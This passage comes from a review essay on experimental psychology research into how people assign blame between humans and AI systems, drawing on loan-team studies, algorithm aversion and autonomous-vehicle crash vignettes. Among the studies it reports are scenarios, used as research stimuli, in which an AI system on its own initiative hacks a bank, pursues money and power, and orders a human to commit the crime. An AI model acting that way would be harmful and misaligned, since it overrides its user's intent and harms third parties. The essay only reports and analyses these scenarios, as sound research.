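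That finding comes closer to showing misattribution than a plain difference in blame between human and machine would, because the participants acknowledged a reason for leniency and apparently gave it no weight. It is not conclusive, because someone who thinks drivers have a duty to stay alert could consider a wandering mind a failing in itself.

### Loan teams with an unknown culprit

In all of these crashes, observers know roughly what each driver did. Nyilasy and colleagues removed that information in four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Each experiment described a bank team that assessed loan applications, in which an employee worked with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found the team responsible for an error but did not identify which member had made it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

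Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged somebody else. The errors ranged from discrimination to wrong file numbers that made extra work for another team.

| Study | People | The team's error | Whose share | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsified client information | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
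| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not afford | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discrimination | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Discrimination | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The human's share was higher with an AI partner in all six comparisons, by 7 to 13 points. The top of the range is 14 in the paper's summary table, which gives the first figure for Study 2 as 65.59 instead of the 64.59 in the main text. The text is probably right, because only 64.59 produces the average effect of 12.15 points that the researchers report across the two kinds of error.

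They explain this by perceived autonomy, meaning how free an observer thinks a person or AI was to act otherwise. People may see an AI system as working within limits set by others. The employee then looks like the only team member who could have questioned or overruled a decision, so people hold the employee more responsible.

Study 2 tested this. After dividing responsibility, participants used six more sliders to say which team member had more freedom, for example to make decisions without consulting anyone. They rated the employee's autonomy 17.6 points higher when the partner was an AI. Among participants with the same type of partner, each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.30 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives about 5.3 points, so perceived autonomy can account for that much of the 12.15-point effect, and something else must account for the other 6.8 points.

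Even the 5.3 points depend on an assumption about which judgment came first. Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, and they asked about it after asking about responsibility. A participant who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might have rated the employee as more autonomous to be consistent. Spellman's point that blame can influence causal judgments raises the same concern. A better test would tell some participants that the employee could overrule the AI and others that the employee could not.

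The researchers found evidence against two other explanations. One was that people who work with an AI feel threatened and take responsibility to restore their sense of worth. In Study 3, participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took slightly less responsibility. The other was that people blame the AI less because they think it has less of a mind. Participants in Study 4 rated the AI lower on abilities such as telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

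Duty, another step in the path model, could also explain this, but the experiments did not measure it. When an employee works with an AI instead of a colleague, the employee is the only team member with professional duties, so participants might give the employee a larger share, whatever they think about freedom.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that responsibility should have been split evenly on average, since participants had no reason to favour either team member, and they stress that people who imagined being the employee had done nothing wrong. But the audit found the whole team at fault, so the employee may have made the mistake. And if only the employee had a duty to check the work, giving the employee more than half the responsibility could be reasonable rather than biased.

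The claim is also comparative, and it is easy to overstate. In Study 1, participants with an AI partner took 47.8 points of responsibility themselves, so on average they still put slightly more on the AI. Their answers varied more than those of participants with a human partner (a standard deviation of 33 points against 24), and some must have put most of the responsibility on the AI while others put most of it on themselves.

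The effect also did not override people's tendency to protect themselves, as the researchers suggest. In Study 4, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave an employee called Jo in the same situation. That difference is about as large as the effect of having an AI partner. The two tendencies seem to operate at the same time.

The questions about responsibility may have increased the effect. In Studies 2 and 3, one of the three sliders asked who should take most of the punishment. Software is hard to punish, so this question probably shifted blame away from the AI. Study 1 used a single slider that did not mention punishment, and it found the smallest difference. A slider with two ends also gave participants no way to blame the bank or the vendor. It could not show whether they blamed the human more or, as in the car experiments, blamed the machine less.

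Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their analysis plans before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the best result. Six differences in the same direction are unlikely to be pure chance, but all four studies were about loans, so independent researchers should repeat the work outside banking. Other experiments have found more blame for machines than for people, so the setting may matter a lot.

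### Workers who explain an AI's decisions

Some bank employees already have to answer for decisions they know an AI system made. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. The five in finance worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or refused loans, and they had to explain the results to customers.

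One banker said that customers don't ask the system why it turned them down: "they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one who got a loan and one who didn't. He could only apologise and say he didn't know why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed important context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result.

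Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the system has the authority to decide but the worker remains accountable for the outcome. The six doctors in the study, by contrast, made the final decision themselves and could ignore the AI's suggestion. The five people in the management group were in between. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the others.

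The interviews show how a person can remain answerable for decisions after software has taken control of them, which is the first half of Elish's argument. They are much weaker evidence about blame, because Lee and colleagues did not talk to customers, and someone who asks a banker for an explanation may see the banker as a messenger. The sample is also small, and most of the people in each kind of role came from a single industry, so it is hard to tell whether the role or the industry caused the problems.

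### When the nearest person could have stepped in

Sometimes the nearest person deserves the blame because they had both the duty and the ability to prevent the harm. The Tempe driver's job was to watch for emergencies, and looking at a phone is a choice, unlike having one's mind wander. Elish herself accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. Excusing every operator who worked with automation would also excuse negligence in jobs where lives depend on attention.

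People do take some account of control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* cites several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when the person inside had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding it. In Awad and colleagues' second study, participants gave 33 points to the person inside a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian, compared with 70 to a human on standby who failed to intervene.

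Participants may have given 33 points to someone who could do nothing just because they avoided the bottom of the scale, since they also gave 36 points to an ordinary car or its maker when a human driver was the only one at fault. People seem to pay more attention to whether an override exists than to whether the person was in a fit state to use it.

That state depends partly on decisions other people made earlier. Researchers have known for decades that people struggle to stay alert while monitoring a reliable machine, so a company that relies on a human standby is taking a foreseeable risk. Such a company also has alternatives. According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the handover problem.

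None of this means the Tempe driver was blameless. She could deserve a good deal of blame without Uber deserving any less. The stronger version of Elish's complaint is that people overlook the other parties once they have found an operator to blame. This can be true even when the operator was careless.

For the same reason, asking whether a person had the formal power to intervene is not enough. Suppose the bank let its loan officer overrule the model but made her defend every disagreement with it to her team, as the recruiting director's colleagues had to. If she confirmed a rejection she thought was wrong, she would deserve some of the blame, and so would the managers who had made it so hard for her to object.

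## The view that the machine takes the blame

Other researchers expect people to blame the machine. If they are right, someone who hears about the bank's rejected applicants will suspect the model before the loan officer, because people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a computer's. Much of the support for this view comes from research on a related question, whether people are willing to rely on algorithms at all.

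### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject or distrust an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how real former students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice predictions and learned how far off they were, some saw the model's results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, with a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

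Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model outperform the human, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. The same pattern appeared in a task about airline passengers, where the human forecasts had almost twice as much error as the model's.

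In every experiment that tested for it, people who had seen the model work had less confidence in it. In the first, confidence averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale among those people and about 3.1 among people who had not seen it work. Seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of four experiments. Pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions.

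Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. Before seeing any results, participants in one of the airline experiments expected the model to place 30 of the 50 American states in exactly the right rank, but it placed only 6. They also overestimated people, expecting 17 correct ranks when humans managed about 2. Seeing results roughly halved both estimates, so participants did learn from the human's errors, but only the model's errors changed how they bet.

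### How far the effect holds now

Those experiments are more than ten years old, and people now use AI far more. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results from 82,751 people and found that customers still respond less favourably on average when firms use AI, such as chatbots and recommendation algorithms.

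The average aversion to AI is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 results from 76,142 people. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person judging an AI would give a more favourable answer than one judging the human alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The effect was smaller in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of competence. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance towards AI among more than 119,000 people.

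*How we really judge AI*, from MIT, describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people favoured AI if they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives the examples of predicting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. Lending is harder to classify, because an applicant may trust software to calculate risk but still want a person to consider the medical bills that caused a bankruptcy.

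*Not all AI is created equal* also found that people are more averse to robots than to plain algorithms, and that aversion is stronger in transport and public safety than in business. Most experiments on blaming machines are about cars, so they may overstate how strongly people would react to a lending model.

### From distrust to blame

Refusing to use an algorithm is different from blaming it. Someone who throws away an inaccurate thermometer expects more bad readings but does not blame the thermometer. A patient can blame a surgeon for a careless mistake and still choose her for the next operation because the other surgeons are worse. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people about performance, confidence and bets, but not about fault.

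Distrust could still turn into blame if people are less forgiving of machines. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article, lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" among several causes of aversion to algorithms. The Living Library's summary defines the term as a larger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. That reaction could make people stop using an algorithm and also judge it harshly.

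When nobody knows who acted, distrust of the model can also change who people think made the error. Suppose either the loan officer or the model made an error, and an observer believes that the model makes such errors three times as often. If both handle the same number of cases, the observer should put the probability that the model was at fault at 75%. This reasoning is sound if the error rates are right, but experience with an algorithm can distort people's estimates of them. After seeing the model work, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were about equally confident in the model and the human, although the human was less accurate. Observers with that impression would suspect both equally when they should suspect the human more, so the model would get more blame than the evidence supports.

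### Crashes with a machine at the wheel

Liu and Du (2021) described crashes of partly automated cars to participants and asked them directly about blame, varying whether the automation or the human driver caused the crash. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for crashes the automation caused than they blamed the driver for crashes the driver caused. They also considered the automation's crashes more severe and less acceptable, and wanted more compensation for them, whether the crash injured or killed the victim.

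Liu and Du suspect that crashes caused by automation arouse stronger negative feelings, which then increase blame, but the evidence on feelings is mixed. *Blame games*, a conference paper, reports an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, regardless of how serious the error was.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) examined whether people make allowances for the difficulty of a situation. Its stories described driving mistakes in simple conditions, in complex ones that demanded more skill, or in novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stopped vehicle. Computers react quickly but handle unfamiliar situations badly, so a fair observer might blame a machine more in a complex situation and less in a novel one.

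In the first study, 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. In the second, 317 participants did the same in complex and novel situations, but the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The type of situation affected blame much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. Across human and machine drivers combined, average blame in the second study was about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

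It is not clear why participants blamed the machines more. People may blame a driver more for failing if they think the driver is skilled, but these participants thought machines were more likely than humans to make mistakes. However, they answered that question after reading about several crashes, which could have lowered their opinion of machines. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard however well they expect them to perform. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which supports this idea, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

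*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) describes a car that cannot stop or swerve to safety, so it must either hit an obstacle and kill the person inside or hit one or more pedestrians. In the first experiment, 360 people rated how morally justifiable each choice was, and they rated every choice as less justifiable when an autonomous vehicle made it than when a human driver did. In a second experiment, the gap narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers called the car Alina and described it as if it had a mind. Beliefs about skill cannot easily explain these results, because neither the human nor the autonomous vehicle drives badly in the stories. The ratings concern the choice, not how much criticism the car deserves, but they suggest that some people object to a machine making such a decision at all.

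### A crash nobody has explained

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, tested a case closer to unclear involvement. They asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection, in which either a taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured its driver. The opening account deliberately left out how the crash happened. At that stage, participants gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8.

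They then learned five facts about the car or the taxi driver, including whether the car or driver had meant to crash or tried to avoid it, and whether the crash was foreseeable. The researchers assigned these facts at random, so on average the evidence was equally bad for both. Blame rose to about 73 points, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. A mild suspicion of the machine seems to have affected blame only until people learned more about the crash.

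That would make the view most relevant in the first days after an incident, before investigators have published anything. But the initial gap was only about four points, and participants always knew who or what was driving. They were unsure how the crash happened, whereas in the lending team's case the doubt is about who made the decision.

The study also shows that people can blame a machine and still blame the people behind it. Participants, who rated each party separately, gave the company operating the self-driving car 68 points, its manufacturer 66 and its programmer 71, compared with 35 for the taxi driver's company and 21 for his driving instructor. In the car experiments of Awad and colleagues, by contrast, sharing the driving with a human reduced the machine's blame. The self-driving car had no human on standby, so participants who wanted to blame a person may have blamed the firms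 instead. The injured driver also got slightly more blame for colliding with a self-driving car (26 points) than with a taxi driver (21).

### Machines that share responsibility with a person

People can hold a machine responsible even when it only gives advice. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, from −100 to 100. A follow-up study used a warning system without AI.

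| Type of assistant | Outcome | People | Change in driver's rating when the assistant was active | Change in assistant's rating when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Crash | 388 | −28 | +47 |
| AI | No crash | 358 | −43 | +137 |
| Plain warning system | Crash | 194 | −17 (not significant) | −14 (not significant) |

Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible but not the plain system, although they regarded both as tools. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated made no difference, so calling it AI, even without a human voice, seems to have been enough for participants to assign it responsibility.

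The comparison is less clear for the driver. The driver's rating also fell when the plain warning system was active, by 17 points compared with 28 for the AI, and the follow-up study had half as many people as the crash part of the main study. A larger study might find that people also excuse the driver a little when a plain warning system is active.

After a crash, participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active AI. When the car avoided a crash, they held the two about equally responsible. The AI therefore got far more credit than blame, which conflicts with the view that people are always eager to blame machines. The AI may have got less blame because an assistant that gives a warning has done its job, even if the driver then crashes.

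An AI relieved a person of some blame in an experiment reported in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020). Participants exchanged text messages with an anonymous partner who secretly worked for the researchers and controlled whether the two reached an agreement. Some participants used a standard messaging app, while others used Google Allo, which suggested AI-written replies they could send with one tap. When the conversation failed, people in the Allo group held their partner less responsible and put some of the responsibility on the AI. The title borrows Elish's term but reverses the roles, with the machine taking blame that would otherwise fall on the person.

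Hohenstein and Jung suggest that people saw the AI as a "coercive agent", as though it had pushed their partner into the disagreement. People seemed to treat it as an agent only when the conversation went badly. This is the reverse of Longin and colleagues' result, but the AI in that study gave warnings, which can hardly cause a crash, while the one in Hohenstein and Jung's study suggested replies, which can start an argument if they are badly chosen.

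The person receiving a message usually can't tell whether the sender wrote it or tapped a smart reply, so this experiment is more relevant to unclear involvement than most of the crash studies. However, it was small. Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication* reports that 113 students took part, or about 28 for each of the four versions. The stakes were also low, because a failed chat with a stranger does little harm. People may be less willing to excuse a partner who has made them lose a job or a loan.

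### Higher expectations but less control

People's beliefs about AI may push their judgments in opposite directions. *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023) reports an experiment in which 541 Americans read about a fatal brain operation or imagined losing a lawsuit over their stolen savings. Either humans or an AI had performed the surgery or reached the verdict. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the human version's fairness at 2.72 and the AI version's at 2.28.

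Jones-Jang and Park explain this partly by expectations. People assume that a machine performs the same way every time, so its failure disappoints them more than a human's would. But they also think an AI has less control over the outcome, perhaps because other people programmed it and chose to use it, which makes them more lenient. In line with both ideas, perceived inconsistency lowered the AI's fairness rating by an estimated 0.10 points, and its apparent lack of control raised it by 0.03.

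Together, the two effects lower the AI's rating by 0.07 points, which leaves 0.37 points, or 84%, of the overall 0.44-point difference unexplained. Some of the rest may come from the stories, since the human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree and the AI had no stated qualifications.

A second experiment with 599 people varied expectations directly. Participants imagined losing a lawsuit or failing to get a job after experts had put their chance of success at either 97% or 50%. They judged humans and AI similarly when the chance was 50%, but were much harsher on the AI when it was 97%. Jones-Jang and Park take this as evidence that people punish AI for falling short of perfection. However, the 97% described the person's prospects, not the AI's record, so a strong candidate rejected by software may simply suspect a malfunction.

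A study of workplace accidents also supports the leniency. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes the study, in which 164 people read about accidents involving a human and a robot. They usually blamed the human if they learned that the human was operating the robot, and tended to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. This fits the path model and is close to Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation of their loan-team results, that the employee seems freer than the AI.

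Judging fairness differs from assigning blame, since a person can think a verdict unfair without blaming the jury. Still, the two processes could help explain why people judge machines harshly in some experiments and favorably in others. People would judge a machine most harshly if it had a reputation for near-perfect performance and nobody supervised it, because both processes would then count against it.

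### Studies that name the culprit

Most of this evidence is a poor guide to unclear cases because the researchers told participants what the machine had done. Liu and Du's participants knew whether the automation had caused the crash. Every story in Franklin and colleagues' experiments described a driver's mistake, and Jones-Jang and Park said who had performed the surgery. Such studies measure how harshly people judge a machine they know failed, not whether people would pick the machine as the culprit in an unclear case.

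An observer who judges machines more harshly can still blame the person more when it is unclear which of them made the error. Suppose an observer would give the lending model 70 points of blame if it had certainly made the error, and the loan officer 60 if she had. The observer thinks there is a 40% chance that it was the model and a 60% chance that it was the officer. Weighting blame by probability gives the model 28 points and the officer 36.

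With these numbers, the model gets more blame than the officer once the chance that it made the error passes about 46%. The extra harshness therefore changes who gets more blame only when that chance is between 46% and 50%. Otherwise, whoever seems more likely to have made the error gets more blame, so a ten-point bias against machines would matter much less than a mistaken belief about who acted.

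Stojilović and colleagues left the cause of the crash open, and Hohenstein and Jung left people to guess at the AI's part in a conversation. In both cases, people put some blame on the machine that they would not have put on a human in its place, or that would otherwise have gone to a human partner. But when Nyilasy and colleagues gave no indication of who was at fault, people held the employee more responsible if the other team member was an AI. None of these researchers asked participants both how likely it was that the machine had acted and how much blame it would deserve if it had, so they can't tell whether someone who blames the machine thinks it probably did it or is just less willing to forgive it.

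## The view that blame follows conduct, whoever or whatever acted

Some researchers think blame depends much more on what a party did than on whether it is human. On their view, people ask who broke a norm (a law, a professional rule or an ordinary moral expectation) and who carried out the harmful act. People would then blame a lending model that broke a rule about as much as a loan officer who broke the same rule. By contrast, researchers who expect people to blame the nearest person and those who expect them to blame the machine both think it matters whether a party is human. The path model also starts from a broken norm, but it requires a party that can understand norms. If the conduct view is right, people give little weight to that requirement when the party is software.

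Norms clearly affect blame when everyone involved is human. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) described two people, Alice and Zoe, who logged in at the same time and caused something bad without breaking any rule. Participants did not blame them for the bad outcome, rating them 0.19 and 0.30 on a scale from −3 (extremely blameworthy) to 3 (extremely praiseworthy).

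### Human and machine rule-breakers

Meier, Wylie and Laham tested this view directly in *Who's to Blame?* (2025). Their three studies, with 628 people in total, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed parties that broke a norm more than parties that followed it. Breaking a norm added about as much blame for machines as for humans.

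This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a study can miss a difference that exists. The three studies averaged about 210 people. An experiment comparing two groups of 100 people, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, will miss a true gap of eight points about half the time. The result may also not apply to the bank's lending team, because its model recommended outcomes to a person and did not act independently.

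In a crash experiment by Stojilović and colleagues with 2,647 participants, conduct affected blame more than whether the driver was human. Participants gave about 9 more points of blame if they learned that the crash was intentional, and 5.5 more if they learned that the driver or car had wanted it. After allowing for first impressions, a human driver got only 2.6 points more than a self-driving car. Of the experiment's 64 combinations of facts and driver, the 14 that attracted the most blame all involved a driver or car that had made no effort to avoid the crash.

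Conduct did not count equally for both, however. Acting intentionally added about 12 points for the human driver but only 6 for the car.

### When blaming one party helps the other

In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one party led people to blame the other less, whether the party was a human or a machine. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on which facts are unclear.

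Weighting blame by probability is fair if only one party acted and nobody knows which. Suppose the loan officer would deserve 80 points of blame for sending an unlawful rejection letter, and there is a 50% chance that she sent it and a 50% chance that the bank's AI agent did. She then gets 40 points. If new logs make it 90% likely that the agent sent the letter, her blame should fall to 8 points, because evidence that the agent sent it is also evidence that she did not.

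But suppose the officer and the model both took part, and she confirmed its scores without reading the files. If investigators discover that the model used an illegal criterion, the model looks worse, but she still didn't read the files. She should be blamed less only if the discovery also shows that she could not have noticed the problem. An observer who blames her less anyway misattributes blame, which is easy to do when nobody knows how much each of them contributed.

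### An employee, a company and a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) varied who acted but kept the conduct the same. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracted company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated Jarvis on scales from 1 to 7.

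Participants considered the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. Leaving aside the variation that other factors explained, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of party for about 4%. Participants also seemed to mean "knew" literally when they agreed that the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings, such as "had information", but participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee or the company.

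Still, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the others in most versions, and the gap was clearest when people fell ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, they even blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did, although the evidence for this is borderline. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect and suggest that once a machine has harmed someone, people want to hold a human responsible and so avoid blaming the machine. They asked only about Jarvis, so they can't tell whether participants shifted the blame to the farming company or the robot's designers. The lower blame after harm is a serious exception to the conduct view, because investigators mostly deal with cases in which someone has been harmed.

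The view may fit cases of discrimination better. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Hong and Williams in which either a human or an AI used racist assumptions to decide whether to parole a prisoner. Participants blamed the human and the AI equally.

### Five experiments about a hacked bank

The most detailed test is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), by Carro and Lagnado. In the basic story, a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention crime, but the AI decides to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

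The table gives the average blame in four of the five studies. Study 3, which reversed the roles, follows the table. The group sizes are those the paper reports, though some of its statistical tests imply slightly different sizes.

| Study | What happened | People | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 45.0 | 78.4 | |
| 2 | User ordered the hack | 54 | 86.8 | 47.5 | |
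| 2 | User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 56 | 49.7 | 73.8 | |
| 2 | AI chose both the goal and the hack | 52 | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| 4 | User ordered the hack, developer had ignored test results | 81 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| 4 | AI chose to hack, developer had not tested enough | 78 | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5 | User ordered the hack, AI had two parts | 80 | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | |
| 5 | AI chose to hack, AI had two parts | 80 | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | |

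The first study fits the conduct view well. Participants blamed the AI much more than Henry and also rated it as more of a cause (80.4 points against 42.2). Only the AI broke the law. But it was also the last to act, and people often see whoever is closest to a harm as its main cause. Of the participants' explanations for their ratings, 18% mentioned a broken norm, 26% mentioned intentions or what a party could foresee, and 20% mentioned autonomy.

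In Study 2, the researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Henry ordered the hack, participants blamed him far more than the AI, even though the AI had carried it out. They also rated him as more of a cause (82.0 against 62.2). By contrast, Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research with two human parties, which found that people usually see the person who carries out an act as the main cause. When the AI chose the method itself, participants blamed it 26 points more, but their blame did not rise further when it also chose the goal. They seem to have cared more about who chose the crime than about how independent the AI was.

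The version in which the AI chose the goal fits poorly with the conduct view. Henry only told the AI that he had promising political projects and wanted to fund a campaign. The AI then sought power and money on its own initiative, yet participants still gave Henry 49.4 points of blame, almost the same as when he told it to make money quickly. They may have avoided the bottom of the scale, but it is hard to see what norm he had broken.

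### The same act by a human and an AI

For Study 3, Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people and swapped the roles. In the version given to 78 of them, an AI told Henry to hack the bank and he obeyed. The other 82 got a version in which the AI only told him to generate money quickly, and he chose to hack. Comparing their blame ratings with those from Study 2 shows how much blame a human and an AI got for doing the same thing.

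| What the party did | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asked the other for money, without mentioning a crime | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank after that request | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in every role, which contradicts the claim that it hardly matters whether the party is human. The comparison is imperfect because the human and AI ratings for each role come from separate studies, and the participants in Study 3 were about seven years older on average. The swapped story, in which an AI orders a man to rob a bank to pay for its own political campaign, was also stranger. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain gaps this large.

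The evidence still supports a weaker version of the view. Conduct seems to determine who gets more blame when one party clearly acted worse, while being human seems to matter more when neither did. When only one party chose to commit the crime, participants blamed that party more, whether it was Henry or the AI. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, both had broken the law, and participants blamed the human more in either role. Blame followed a similar pattern in Awad and Levine's crashes. If only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got more blame, and if both had, the human did.

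Supporters of the stronger version could reply that the acts in Study 3 differed. Henry could have refused the AI's order, whereas people may assume that an AI has to obey, in which case Henry made the worse choice. This reply is plausible, but it gives up much of what made the view distinctive. If people presume that humans can refuse and machines can't, then learning that a party is human does change how much they blame it.

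Supporters could also argue that people apply different norms to humans and machines. Stuart and Kneer describe experiments with a runaway trolley in which participants blamed a robot more than a human for not sacrificing one person to save several. Perhaps people think robots have a stronger duty to save the larger number. But if any difference in blame can be explained as a difference in norms, no experiment could show the view is wrong. To avoid this, supporters would need to measure which norms people apply to humans and machines before asking about blame.

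### Adding a developer or dividing the AI

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company found during testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had not tested the system properly, and Henry left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

Developers got about as much blame for not testing properly (82.2) as for ignoring what their tests had shown (77.8), and the difference was not significant. This is surprising given Stuart and Kneer's finding that knowledge matters most. But the two versions also differed in other ways. In the version where the company ignored its tests, Henry deliberately ordered the crime, and some participants may have blamed the company less because he was such an obvious culprit.

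Henry received less blame in the shopping version (36.4) than in the similar version of Study 2 (49.7), even though his conduct was slightly worse because he had neglected to supervise the AI. The trade-off that Meier and colleagues found could explain this. However, the developer's presence did not significantly reduce the AI's blame, so the trade-off lowered blame only for the other human. It also did not lower Henry's blame when he had ordered the hack himself. Participants rated blame on separate scales, so blaming a developer did not force them to blame Henry less.

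In Study 5, the story divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When Henry had ordered the hack, participants blamed the two parts about equally. When he had only asked for money, they blamed the tool more than the model, at 79.3 points against 69.9, even though the model had worked out how to turn a harmless request into a crime. This supports the idea that people pay attention to who carried out the act.

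The division also lowered Henry's score for asking for money. He got 28.2 points, compared with 45.0 in Study 1, where he did the same thing in an almost identical story but the AI was a single system. Real agents also often have several parts. MJ Rathbun, for example, combined the OpenClaw software with language models from several companies. If this result holds outside the experiment, a news report that explained those parts could have led readers to blame the operator less than a report that mentioned only "an AI agent".

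### When nobody knows who broke the rule

Everyone in the bank-hacking experiments knew who had done what. When people don't know this, the conduct view predicts that they will give more blame to whoever seems more likely to have broken the rule. If the loan officer and the AI agent seem equally likely to have sent an unlawful rejection, they should get equal blame. Stojilović and colleagues' results come close to this, since the human and the car were only four points apart before participants learned any details. The loan-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues are harder to explain, because having an AI teammate raised the employee's share of the blame. Supporters of the conduct view would have to show that participants thought the employee was more likely to have made the error, or more clearly obliged to prevent it.

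The averages from Studies 2 and 3 suggest that Henry would get more blame than the AI even when the evidence pointed moderately towards the AI. Suppose that one of them asked the other for money, the other chose to hack the bank, and nobody knows which of them did which. If Henry chose to hack, he gets 93.9 points of blame and the AI gets 25.9. If the AI chose to, it gets 73.8 and Henry gets 49.7. An observer who weights blame by probability would give Henry about 72 points and the AI about 50 if the two cases seemed equally likely. The observer would blame the AI more than Henry only if they thought there was at least a 74% chance that the AI had chosen to hack.

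The view also suggests that people who can't identify the main culprit will look for another broken rule. If nobody can tell whether the officer or the agent sent the letter, people can still blame the bank for letting them share an account. In Study 4, the developer that had not tested its system got more blame than the AI that hacked the bank, so an indirect failure can attract a lot of blame. But participants in that study knew the AI had hacked the bank. If they had not known, they might have blamed the developer even more, or been less sure that its failure mattered.

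## Why the experiments disagree

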